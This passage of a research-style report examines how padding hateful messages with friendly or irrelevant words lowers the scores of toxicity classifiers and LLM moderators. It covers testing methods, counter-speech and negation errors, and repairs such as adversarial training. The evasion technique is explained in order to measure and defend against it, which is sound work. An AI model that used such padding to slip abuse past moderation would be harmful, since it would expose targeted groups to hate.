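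Each sentence should appear with several pairs of phrases, because a single phrase may have an unusual effect on a particular model. The test should also include versions with the phrases before the hostile sentence, after it and, if the message has two hostile sentences, between them. Position mattered little in Berezin and colleagues' tests, but it affected the language models that Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested.

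The test also needs harmless controls. The tester adds the same phrases to harmless sentences and checks how often the classifier flags them. Without this step, a classifier that flagged every message with an odd extra phrase would get a perfect result, because adding a phrase would never stop it from flagging a hostile sentence.

Finally, people who don't know what the classifier decided need to judge whether the padded sentences are still hostile. If most of them think a phrase has made a sentence harmless, the tester should drop that sentence from both the positive and the neutral results, so that the two flip rates describe the same set of sentences.

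### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a classifier flags 180 of 200 hostile sentences. All 180 keep their hostile label when people check them. The tester adds one positive and one neutral phrase to the end of each.

| Version | Still flagged | No longer flagged | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral phrase added | 162 | 18 | 18 / 180 = 10% |
| Positive phrase added | 126 | 54 | 54 / 180 = 30% |

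The neutral phrases show that adding words of any kind accounts for about 10 points of the 30%. Positive wording accounts for the other 20, provided that the positive and neutral phrases differ in no other important way. A tester who used only positive phrases might have attributed the whole 30% to positive wording.

The flip rate excludes the 20 hostile sentences that the classifier missed from the start. If it still misses them, recall over all 200 hostile sentences falls from 0.90 to 0.81 with neutral phrases and to 0.63 with positive ones.

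Ordinary words can also have slightly negative weights, so the 10% does not measure dilution alone. Testing neutral phrases about different subjects would help show how much of the effect depends on word choice.

The difference of 20 points also has a margin of error, which depends on whether the same sentences flip in both versions. Suppose that 12 sentences flip with either phrase. Then 42 flip only with the positive phrase and 6 flip only with the neutral one. If b is 42, c is 6 and n is 180, the calculation is:

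difference = (b − c) / n = 36 / 180 = 0.20

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(48 − 7.2) / 180 ≈ 0.035

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 13 to 27 points. The effect is clearly not zero, but its size is uncertain. This calculation assumes that the sentences are independent. If the 180 sentences come from ten templates, they are so similar that the true uncertainty is probably much larger. In that case, the tester should count templates as well as sentences, and report whether a few templates cause most of the flips.

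Suppose the classifier flags 10 of 200 harmless control sentences before padding. Flagging 9 afterwards would be reassuring. If it flagged 60, it would be reacting to the added phrases themselves, so a low flip rate on the hostile sentences would no longer be a good sign.

### Do the sentences look like real comments?

*GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) objects that *HateCheck*'s templates are too simple and do not resemble what people write online. A template also makes the same claim about every group, whereas real hate often relies on stereotypes about a particular group. A classifier might therefore handle "I hate [IDENTITY]" perfectly and still miss most of the hate on a real site.

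Researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write new test cases for 24 of *HateCheck*'s functions, leaving out the five about spelling. A second language model checked whether each case had the intended label and fitted its function, which reduced 5,874 candidates to 4,731. The new sentences were less repetitive than the templated ones.

The new sentences also had a much lower perplexity than those in *HateCheck* (21.5 compared with 67.5), meaning that a language model could predict them more easily. Jin and colleagues treat low perplexity as a sign of naturalness. However, text written by one language model is often predictable to another. The low perplexity shows that the sentences are fluent, but not that they resemble real comments, which are full of slang, errors and abrupt changes of subject.

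The new sentences revealed different weaknesses. HateBERT, a version of BERT adapted to abusive language, did worse on *GPT-HateCheck* than on *HateCheck* for 10 of the 13 hateful functions and better for only one. In three functions, the gap was as large as 30 percentage points. The researchers noticed that GPT-3.5 often expressed hate without slurs or swear words, which partly explains why its sentences were harder.

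Generated cases need checking too. Human raters agreed with the intended label in about 93% of the cases they examined, and an expert judged that 89% tested the intended function. If 7% of the supposedly hostile sentences in a padding test were harmless, some of the recorded flips would be correct decisions.

*GPT-HateCheck* doesn't test padding, because it reuses *HateCheck*'s functions and none of them covers it. Its sentences could still serve as a second set of starting texts for the phrase-insertion test. Real hostile comments would be better because people wrote them. The tester can add phrases to them with the same template, though the padded result would still be artificial.

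In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) say that a change to a test case must preserve the meaning, resemble something real users do, and be clearly defined. To find realistic changes, they examined 2,000 real messages and found 121 toxic ones that appeared to have been deliberately altered to evade moderation. They also cite a study in which 44% of the cases produced by leading automatic methods had a changed meaning or bad grammar. Adding a fixed phrase avoids much of this problem because it leaves the original sentence intact, but the phrase can still look strange beside it.

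### What a pass means

*HateCheck* warns that a good result on one of its functional tests shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness. The same is true of a phrase-insertion test. If none of 180 independent sentences flips, the true flip rate for similar sentences and phrases could still be as high as about 3 / 180, or 1.7%, at the 95% confidence level.

That limit applies only to text like that in the test. A classifier might withstand five friendly words but not fifty, or a remark about the morning but not a compliment. A test with five-word phrases would not have shown how badly WildGuard did with thousands of words of filler in *LongGuard*.

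## When should the surrounding words change the verdict?

The words around a hateful sentence should change a classifier's verdict when they change what the writer is saying, as a denial or condemnation does but an unrelated friendly ending doesn't. Some classifiers have both flagged people who object to hate and missed hate that ends with cheerful words.

### Additions that change the meaning

Gröndahl and colleagues wrote that adding harmless material to hate speech should not change its status. That is right for padding, but some other additions should change the verdict, as these invented examples show.

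| Text | Is it hateful? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "[IDENTITY] are disgusting. It is a lovely morning." | Yes | The weather has nothing to do with the attack. |
| "I don't think that [IDENTITY] are disgusting." | No | The writer denies the attack. |
| "Saying '[IDENTITY] are disgusting' is cruel." | No | The writer condemns the attack. |
| "He said '[IDENTITY] are disgusting', and he was right." | Yes | The writer agrees with the attack. |
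| "[IDENTITY] are disgusting. Only joking." | Disputed | Readers disagree about whether a joke excuses it. |

All five texts contain the same attack, so a program that looked only for the attack would give them all the same verdict. Checking for quotation marks wouldn't be enough either, because people quote an attack to support it as well as to reject it.

Sarcasm can make a message hostile even when all its words are friendly. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a Wikipedia user who replied "Great argument!" to a comment that called someone "inherently stupid". The reply looks like praise on its own but is probably sarcastic in that conversation. None of *HateCheck*'s tests covers sarcasm, so its results apply only to clearer cases.

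### Denials and counter-speech in 2020

Counter-speech is a reply that opposes hate. One of Röttger and colleagues' interviewees complained that moderation systems flag people who quote someone to call them out. *HateCheck* therefore has one test for counter-speech that quotes hate and another for counter-speech that refers to it without quoting it, such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting". A third test covers negated hate, such as "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die".

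In December 2020, Perspective correctly classified only 5 of the 133 negated hate sentences (3.8%), along with 15.6% of the counter-speech with quotations and 18.4% of the counter-speech without them. The researchers used its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5, because that score was closer than the toxicity score to their definition of hate speech. Their two BERT models did a little better, correctly classifying 12% to 13% of the negated hate and 27% to 33% of the counter-speech.

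By contrast, Perspective correctly classified 96.4% of the sentences where negation makes a positive statement hateful. A model that accounted for negation should have done well on both kinds of sentence. Perspective seems instead to have flagged most sentences that combined a group's name with negative wording, regardless of how the negation changed the meaning.

### How one model can make both mistakes

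A classifier that adds up word weights could ignore "don't", which reverses the meaning of a sentence, but react to a stray "love". People use "don't" in both toxic and harmless messages, so its weight may be close to 0. The invented classifier would then score "I don't hate you" at 0.88, the same as "I hate you", but "I hate you love" at only 0.38. At a threshold of 0.8, it would flag the harmless sentence and miss the hostile one.

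A transformer can learn how "don't" affects the words after it, but only if training rewards this. Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models with the same design but different training data. One correctly labelled 22% of positive statements such as "I love [IDENTITY]", and the other 53%. They concluded that the composition of the training data matters, and suggested adding more examples of negated hate, counter-speech and reclaimed slurs.

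In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) gave the language model GPT-3.5 a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no answer. The model made both mistakes, wrongly flagging 59% of the counter-speech that quoted hate and missing 36% of hateful sentences with a positive emoji. It missed only 1% of a smaller set of similar sentences without one.

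### Language models on the same sentences

Language models have improved on these tests, though not steadily. The table gives the percentage of harmless English sentences that three models labelled correctly. The figures for Llama-3 and Flan-T5 come from *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), which averaged its results over several definitions of hate speech.

| Harmless sentences | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3 | Flan-T5 |
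|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate | 91% | 63% | 78% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 41% | 6% | 15% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 60% | 20% | 31% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 75% | 29% | 52% |

Llama-3 did worse than Perspective on counter-speech with quotations, although it missed at most 8% of the sentences in any hateful category. It was good at finding hateful phrases but poor at recognising when the writer rejected them.

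GPT-3.5's results also depended on the language. Das and colleagues report that it correctly labelled 100% of the negated hate in Portuguese but only 34% in Hindi. Its accuracy on counter-speech with quotations ranged from 1% in Arabic to 41% in English.

The newest results are much better. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four commercial language models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was between 95% and 97%. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it, while Perspective had wrongly flagged 146 of them in 2020.

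MiniMax's explanations often described the hateful phrase as a quotation but still labelled it objectionable. Wang and Song caution that such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If they do, the model recognised the quotation but applied a stricter rule than *HateCheck*'s. A site that bans certain phrases even in quotations might want that rule, but the rule would also silence some people who quote abuse to report it.

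Some of the remaining errors come from different definitions of what should be flagged. All four models were wrong about the same 26 sentences, and 24 of these were abuse of individuals or of groups without protected status. "You are human garbage" is not hate speech by *HateCheck*'s definition, but a toxicity classifier should flag it.

The high scores may also overstate what the models can do. *HateCheck*'s sentences have been public for years, so the models may have been trained on them. The results are good evidence of progress on short denials and quotations, but they don't show that the models can ignore padding, because *HateCheck* doesn't test for it.

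### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group with affection or pride. The words around a reclaimed slur can show how the writer means it, but often the reader also has to know who the writer is. *HateCheck* has 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs, and Perspective labelled 28.4% of them correctly in 2020. Its accuracy was 80% on sentences with one slur, 73% on those with another, and 0% on those with the other three.

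Real posts are still difficult to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight language-model systems and Perspective on 300 social media posts that contained one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had rated each post, assuming that its writer also belonged to the group. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the systems' agreement with the majority of raters ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. The study used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so newer ones may do better.

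The researchers also tried telling some of the systems about reclaimed slurs. For ShieldGemma, a moderation model, they added a line to the policy saying that reclaimed language was not a violation. This lowered its average score by 0.13 for reclaimed slurs and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma wrongly flagged fewer reclaimed slurs, but it became no better at telling the two uses apart. An instruction to be more lenient can therefore increase the risk of missing real abuse, much as a negative weight for friendly words does.

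### Curse words and names of groups

A harmless addition can also raise a score too much. When Gröndahl and colleagues added a curse word to inoffensive sentences in 2018, Perspective's toxicity score rose from 0.03 to 0.82 for "You are great" and from 0.06 to 0.85 for "I am so tired". Neither sentence attacked anyone, but both writers would have received a warning on a site with Talk's default threshold of 0.8.

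Whether swear words make a classifier flag harmless sentences depends on what its score is meant to measure. Perspective's "identity attack" score was correct for 98% of *HateCheck*'s harmless sentences with swear words.

Names of groups can cause the same error. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon and colleagues studied it using toxic and harmless sentences about identity groups, which they generated from templates. Röttger and colleagues cite this work as evidence that classifiers can be too sensitive to such names, but note that it did not validate the sentences' labels. In Röttger and colleagues' own tests, which had validated labels, Perspective wrongly flagged 16% of neutral statements such as "I live with two [IDENTITY]" and 46% of positive ones such as "I love [IDENTITY]". So positive words do not always make a classifier more lenient.

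The problem was still common in commercial services in 2024. Hartmann and colleagues audited five of these services and found that all five as a group flagged too much harmless content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, as well as too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs.

The name of a group can also make a model miss hate. Wang and Song compared sentences that were identical except for the group. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other six groups. It described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. When the researchers gave it a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic, the gap was still 6.7 points, and the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

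### The word "you"

Changing a single pronoun can change a current language model's verdict. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not when "you" was replaced with "they".

Yue compared Haiku's labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Haiku flagged 12% of the comments that most raters considered harmless and that didn't contain "you" or a related word like "your". It flagged 51% of the harmless comments with at least four such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of these comments, respectively. All seven language models in the study reacted too strongly to these words. Even when each model flagged as many comments overall as the raters did, it was 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a harmless comment with at least four of these words as one with none.

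Yue edited the pronouns to test whether they caused the false alarms. In a sample of harmless replies from deep in comment threads, changing "you" to "they" reduced the share that Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share from 9.8% to 14.6%. The pronoun therefore had an effect separate from the comment's length or subject.

Some of these false alarms may be the raters' mistakes. Yue's examples include "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which no rater called toxic, although many people would take it as an insult. Changing "you" to "they" also changes the target. A classifier may reasonably treat an insult as worse when it targets the reader, but a reading recommendation is harmless with either pronoun.

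### Judging a comment in its conversation

People's judgments of whether a comment is toxic depend partly on the conversation around it. Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed 250 Wikipedia comments to two separate groups of raters. One group saw each comment alone, and the other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The two groups' majority labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Most raters labeled nine of these toxic only with the context and four only without it.

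Raters who saw the context labelled 16 comments as toxic, and raters who didn't see it considered 9 of those harmless. Those 9 are a small share of all comments but a large share of the toxic ones. However, each group had only three raters per comment, so some labels would probably have differed even if both groups had seen the same thing.

In a larger study, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected new ratings for 10,000 news comments, this time showing raters the previous comment. The toxic or harmless label stayed the same for 94.7% of the comments, but the share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. For instance, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile unless you know that someone had asked for the title of a "hell out" movie.

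In both studies, seeing the conversation changed about one label in twenty. On balance, it made Wikipedia comments look more toxic and news comments less toxic. The news study compared new raters with people who had labelled the comments earlier, so differences between the two groups may explain part of its result.

Giving classifiers the previous comment has not reliably improved them. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several classifiers with and without it and found no evidence that it helped. Only 210 of their 20,000 comments were toxic, so the models had few toxic examples to learn from. Xenos and colleagues found that joining the previous comment to the text reduced Perspective's errors only on comments where context had substantially changed raters' opinions. Dilution might explain some of that improvement. Raters usually found these comments less toxic when they saw the context,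 so any extra text that lowered Perspective's score would often have brought it closer to their ratings.

Adding context can also increase a current language model's error. Deeper replies in a thread contain more second-person words, so Haiku's ratings wrongly showed toxicity rising with depth. When Yue also gave it the previous comment, its ratings overstated the rise among replies by 1.59 percentage points per level, compared with 1.29 without the comment. Human raters who saw the previous comment found no such rise.

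### What a repair must do

A keyword filter for "disgusting" would still flag "[IDENTITY] are disgusting" after positive words were added, so its flip rate would be 0%. But it would also flag every post that quotes the sentence to condemn it.

A developer therefore needs to test a repair by adding two sets of words to the same hostile sentences. The first set is padding, which shouldn't stop the classifier from flagging the message. The second set denies or condemns the attack, so the classifier should no longer flag the message. *HateCheck* is a good source for the second set because each of its harmless sentences closely resembles a hateful one. As in the phrase-insertion test, people should check the labels. The developer should separately report sentences they disagree on, such as jokes and slurs from an unknown writer.

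A successful fix would lower the flip rate on padded hate without increasing false alarms on denials, counter-speech and other harmless messages. To do this, the classifier has to ignore words that leave the attack unchanged while still responding to words that change what the writer is saying.

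## Does training on padded examples help?

Retraining a classifier on padded examples usually restores most of its ability to catch hate with similar padding, but it helps less with unfamiliar padding. Retraining can also cause false alarms, especially if the developer pads only the hostile examples.

### How adversarial training works

A developer copies hostile messages from the training data, adds harmless text to the copies and keeps the hostile label. The classifier then trains on both the originals and the copies. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training on altered examples that keep their correct labels. The copies help because ordinary training data contains very few hostile messages with friendly words in them.

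The invented classifier scores "I hate you love" at 0.38, although the correct label is 1. With a step size of 0.1, training on this example raises the weight of "love" by 0.1 × (1 − 0.38), or 0.062. Training on a harmless "I love you", which scores 0.05, lowers the weight by only 0.005. The padded example has a much larger effect because its score is much further from the correct label. After enough padded examples, "love" loses most of its negative weight.

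The same step also raises the weights of "hate" and "you" by 0.062. The classifier therefore becomes more resistant partly by giving more weight to every other word in the hostile message, including harmless ones like "you". A transformer could in principle avoid this side effect because it can treat the same word differently in different sentences.

### Why harmless messages need padding too

Suppose a developer has 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless messages, and pads copies with a phrase containing the word "sunny". The weight of "sunny" can be estimated roughly as in Naive Bayes, by comparing the share of messages in each class that contain it:

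weight = ln (share of hateful messages / share of harmless messages)

| Training data | Hateful messages with "sunny" | Harmless messages with "sunny" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages only | 5 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 | −2.3 |
| With padded copies of the hateful messages | 1,005 of 2,000 | 50 of 1,000 | +2.3 |
| With padded copies of all messages | 1,005 of 2,000 | 1,050 of 2,000 | −0.04 |

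Padding only the hateful training messages teaches the classifier to treat "sunny" as strong evidence of hate, so it may flag people chatting about the weather. The word gets almost no weight if the non-hateful messages are padded too.

Berezin and colleagues padded half of the toxic comments in a dataset and trained DistilBERT to tell the padded ones from the rest. It reached an F1 of 0.99, whereas their best F1 for recognising toxic comments was 0.82. If only the toxic comments in a training set are padded, a model can therefore learn to detect the padding more easily than the toxicity.

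Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, found what looks like a shortcut of this kind. They trained a BERT model on Davidson and colleagues' tweets and then on *HateCheck*, where every sentence with spaces between the letters of a word is hateful. One harmless tweet in the ordinary test data used spaced-out letters to ask for a scholarship. The probability the model gave that this tweet was harmless fell from 98% before the training on *HateCheck* to 1% afterwards. A single tweet can't prove what the model had learned, but the researchers also suspected that the one-sided examples caused the change.

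### Retraining the seven hate speech classifiers

Gröndahl and colleagues retrained all seven of their models and tested them again on padded hate speech. These are the F1 scores on the hateful class before and after retraining.

| Model | Data | No padding | Harmless-message words: before | After | Common words: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character logistic regression | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
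| Character neural network | Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | racist and sexist tweets | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network | racist and sexist tweets | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network | tweets about refugees and Muslims | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Convolutional-recurrent network | Davidson and colleagues' tweets, two classes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
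| Word logistic regression | Davidson and colleagues' tweets, three classes | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Five of the seven models came within 0.08 of their original scores. Words from harmless messages had lowered the recurrent network's score from 0.70 to 0.15, but it recovered almost completely. Of the five, the character models had the largest remaining gap.

Retraining on examples padded with words from harmless messages raised the score of the convolutional-recurrent network trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets only from 0.01 to 0.27. Gröndahl and colleagues attribute this limited recovery to class imbalance, since only 1,430 of the 24,783 tweets are hateful. They expected the model to associate the added words with the much larger non-hateful class. This explanation implies that they padded both classes, as they say they did when they retrained the models on misspellings.

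Imbalance alone doesn't explain the weak recovery, at least in a model that adds up word weights. If a word appears in half of the hateful messages and half of the harmless ones, its weight is ln 1, or 0, however many more harmless messages there are. The imbalance changes the bias instead. A possible reason for the weak recovery is that most of the non-hateful tweets in this dataset are offensive and so resemble hate speech. The model had trouble telling them apart even without padding, when its F1 was only 0.43.

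Retraining lowered the score of the three-class logistic regression, which had resisted padding, from 0.45 to 0.30. The researchers think class imbalance was probably the cause here too. Most of the training tweets are offensive, so retraining may have taught the model to associate the added words with that class. A developer should therefore check that a classifier is vulnerable to padding before retraining it on padded examples.

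The same experiment shows how much retraining depends on repetition. When the researchers replaced letters with digits according to a fixed rule, retraining brought six of the seven models to within 0.02 of their original scores or above them. When they removed all the spaces, retraining did not help the word models, which still scored between 0.00 and 0.02, because the joined messages in the test differed from those in training.

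Padding is more like the digits than the missing spaces, because the researchers drew the added words from limited lists. If they used the same lists for training and testing, as they seem to have done, most of the added words in the test had already appeared in training. In that case, the high scores show that retraining can counter padding with familiar words, but not that the models had learned to ignore irrelevant words in general.

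The number of false alarms is also uncertain. The researchers padded only hateful texts in the test, so a retrained model that had learned to flag padded harmless messages would not have scored lower. They give no scores for the retrained models on unpadded messages either, so the effect on ordinary moderation is unknown.

### From added words to added sentences

Berezin and colleagues retrained DistilBERT on toxic comments with added words or sentences. Before retraining, added sentences reduced its F1 on toxic comments from 0.80 to 0.44, while added words hardly changed it. After retraining, its F1 was 0.82 with either kind of padding, and it did equally well on unpadded comments. Unlike the 2018 experiment, this one shows that retraining can restore performance on padded text without lowering F1 on ordinary text.

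The researchers then took a model trained on one kind of padding and tested it on the other kind. The F1 scores below for the retrained models are calculated from the researchers' reported precision and recall.

| Padding in the test | Padding in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | none | not reported | not reported | 0.44 |
| Sentences | words | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
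| Words | none | not reported | not reported | 0.79 |
| Words | sentences | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Training on comments padded with words helped the model a lot with comments padded with sentences, although it still missed about a third of the toxic ones. Training on comments padded with sentences seems to have made the model worse at handling added words than it was with no special training, assuming both tests used the same amount of padding.

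The two retrained models also made different kinds of mistakes. For every 1,000 toxic comments, the word-trained model caught 680 and raised about 75 false alarms. The sentence-trained model caught 930 and raised about 700. A site with enough moderators to review flagged comments might accept the second result, but a site that removed them automatically would delete many non-toxic comments.

Berezin and colleagues tried padding only the toxic comments and tried padding all comments, but they don't say which version produced these figures. If these come from padding only the toxic comments, some of the 700 false alarms may have come from a shortcut like the one in the "sunny" example.

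They conclude that developers need defences for both words and sentences, and warn that better or longer additions could make adversarial training much harder. Naik and colleagues' retrained network also had trouble with a new phrase. Developers should therefore keep whole types of padding, not just individual phrases, out of the training data and use them only for testing.

### Training on *HateCheck*

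A developer might also try to fix a classifier by training it on the functional tests it fails. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried this with BERT models already trained on two collections of tweets. They trained each model further on part of *HateCheck* and tested it on the rest, leaving out a different part each time.

*HateCheck*'s 29 functions belong to 11 classes. For example, the negation class contains hateful sentences like "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter" and harmless ones like "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die". In one experiment, the researchers left a single function out of training, so a model tested on hateful negation could still learn from harmless negation. In another, they left out the whole class, so the model trained on no negation examples from *HateCheck*.

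Accuracy improved significantly on functions the models had not seen. It improved even more on groups they had not seen, probably because *HateCheck* uses the same templates for every group. But accuracy on unseen classes fell slightly, a drop small enough to be due to chance. *Checking HateCheck* concludes that the models had mostly learned things that carried over between functions of the same class.

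*HateCheck* doesn't test for padding, so training on it probably wouldn't help a classifier flag hate padded with friendly words. The training also significantly lowered the models' F1 on ordinary tweets, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes, even though the models did extremely well on the kinds of *HateCheck* sentences they had trained on. A developer who looked only at the *HateCheck* scores would have thought the models were much better.

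Luz de Araujo and Roth followed up on other language tasks in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023). They found that mixing ordinary examples into this extra training prevented much of the damage. On a reading comprehension dataset, a model gave exactly the right answer 85% of the time before extra training and 4% after training on the test cases alone. A model trained on ordinary questions and test cases together still got 85% right.

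That study also used a kind of training that compares two versions of a text instead of relying on a label. Applied to padding, it would penalise a classifier for scoring a message and its padded copy differently. If p is the score of the original and q the score of the padded copy, the penalty is:

penalty = −[p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln (1 − q)]

If the classifier scores the original 0.90 and the padded copy 0.60, the penalty is 0.55. If both score 0.90, the penalty is 0.33, the lowest possible for that original score. Developers could apply this penalty to unlabelled messages, both hostile and harmless. However, a classifier that gave every message the same score would also be unaffected by padding, so the training still needs ordinary labelled examples. Luz de Araujo and Roth suggested in 2022 that such training might prevent shortcuts like the one with spaced-out letters, but they did not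 test it on hate speech in their follow-up.

### Examples written to fool a classifier

People can look for new weaknesses each time the classifier is retrained, whereas automatic padding repeats the same few changes. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write messages that a RoBERTa classifier would get wrong. They then retrained the classifier on these messages and asked the annotators to fool the new version. The process produced 41,255 examples over four rounds.

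The first classifier had trained on nearly 469,000 examples from existing datasets, but it misclassified 54.7% of the annotators' messages. The classifier in the last round misclassified 27.7%. These figures come from different messages, so comparing the classifiers on the same test messages is fairer. On test messages from the fourth round, the average F1 over the two classes was 0.61 for the first classifier and 0.76 for the last, which had not trained on that round's messages.

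From the second round on, half of the examples were made by slightly editing other examples so that the label flipped. An annotator might negate an attack, quote it in order to criticise it, or change its target from a protected group to the local council. The two versions share most of their words, so a model can't classify both correctly from those words alone. For padding, a developer could make a similar pair by adding the same friendly sentence to an attack and to a negated version of it.

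The results on *HateCheck* suggest that the balance between hateful and harmless examples matters. The classifier's overall accuracy on *HateCheck* rose from 60% in the first round to 95% in the fourth. After training on the first round's messages, 65% of which were hateful, it correctly labelled 91% of *HateCheck*'s hateful sentences but only 67% of the harmless ones, a lower share than before. The last classifier, which had also trained on two rounds of paired examples, correctly labelled 95% of the hateful sentences and 93% of the harmless ones. But it had more data of every kind, so the pairs may not explain all of the improvement.

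*HateCheck* was not a fully independent test either. In the second round, the researchers gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to try, some of which *HateCheck* also covers. They found 21 sentences that matched *HateCheck*'s except for capital letters and punctuation. In later rounds, they also banned simple templates such as "[IDENTITY] are [negative attribute]", because a model could easily learn the pattern. Training on too many templates can make a classifier seem better than it is.

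Kirk and colleagues ran three more rounds of the method, this time with emoji, and collected 5,912 examples. Annotators changed either the emoji or the text of each message to make a version with the opposite label, so that the same emoji appeared in hateful and harmless messages. The new models were much better at detecting hate expressed with emoji and remained good at detecting hate in plain text. However, the overall improvement doesn't show how much better they became when a positive emoji follows a hateful sentence, which is the case closest to padding.

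### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga compared adversarial training with a repair that needs no retraining, which was to switch off the two attention heads that contributed most to errors on altered texts. Their altered texts replace words instead of adding them, so the results are only indirect evidence about padding. The adversarial training, called augmentation, used one altered text for every three unaltered ones. The table shows the percentage of texts that each model labelled correctly.

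| Model and data | Unaltered: before repair | Unaltered: heads off | Unaltered: augmentation | Altered: heads off | Altered: augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 95% | 95% | 89% | 66% | 66% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94% | 94% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82% | 81% | 83% | 29% | 45% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86% | 86% | 86% | 30% | 59% |

Before any repair, the models labelled almost none of the altered texts correctly. On Jigsaw comments, switching off two heads looks like the better choice, because it helped at least as much as augmentation and hardly affected accuracy on unaltered text. But the Jigsaw results are weak evidence about missed abuse. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments that the researchers tried to alter were toxic, while the alterations made BERT mislabel 5,026 comments and RoBERTa 2,415. At least three quarters of the mislabelled comments in each case were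 therefore harmless ones that the model had started to flag. This means the repairs mainly removed false alarms rather than the misses that padding causes.

Switching off the heads also made the models miss more ordinary abuse. The Jigsaw RoBERTa model's accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points when 10% of the test comments were toxic and by 36.9 points when 90% were. If the repair changed accuracy on each class by the same amount in both tests, these figures imply that recall on toxic comments fell by about 41 points. The table shows only a small loss because few of its Jigsaw comments were toxic.

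Augmentation had the opposite problem on Jigsaw comments. Only 7.9% of the unaltered comments were toxic, so a program that flagged nothing would have been 92% accurate. The augmented models were 89% and 84% accurate, so they must have raised many false alarms.

The RoBERTa model trained on ToxiGen allows a fairer comparison, because about 45% of its altered texts were toxic. Augmentation raised its accuracy on altered texts to 59%, about twice its accuracy with the heads switched off, without reducing its accuracy on unaltered text.

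### How much altered text to use

Research on question answering suggests that too many altered examples can be harmful. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), researchers trained a small transformer on passages with an added distracting sentence, mixed with ordinary passages in five proportions. The model best balanced performance on altered and ordinary passages when 10% or 20% of the training examples were altered. At 30% or more, performance collapsed, which the researchers took as a sign that the model was learning peculiarities of the added sentences. The best share may be different for toxicity, so a developer would have to try several and test each on new padding and ordinary messages.

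*PEACE 2.0* (2026) describes a tool that alters indirectly hateful messages while preserving their meaning, for instance by inserting random words or translating them into another language and back. A developer who trained a classifier on its output would still need to make the same changes to harmless messages.

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* that defences usually protect against changes at only one level, such as characters, words or whole sentences. They combine adversarial training with a language model that rewrites each incoming message several times without changing its meaning. Several classifiers score all the versions, and a weighted average of the scores determines the verdict. They report better accuracy on altered hate speech, rumours and extremist content.

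That approach may help less with padding than with misspellings. A faithful rewrite of "I hate you. It is a lovely morning" would correct any misspelling but keep the remark about the morning, so every version might get the same low score. The developer could tell the language model to leave out irrelevant remarks, but it might then also remove a denial or a condemnation that should change the classification.

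## Can a classifier be built so that harmless words never lower the score?

If a classifier adds up word weights, forbidding negative weights ensures that adding words to a message never lowers its score. But then adding "not" to deny a hateful statement can't lower the score either. Other designs score a message in parts, look only for hateful words, or check shortened copies of the text, and most have a version of the same problem.

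### Removing the negative weights

A monotone classifier is one whose score cannot fall when words are added. The simplest kind records whether each word in its vocabulary is present (x = 1) or absent (x = 0), and gives every word a weight of zero or more:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ, where every w ≥ 0

Adding a word either changes its x from 0 to 1 or leaves every x the same. Since no weight is negative, neither z nor the probability can fall.

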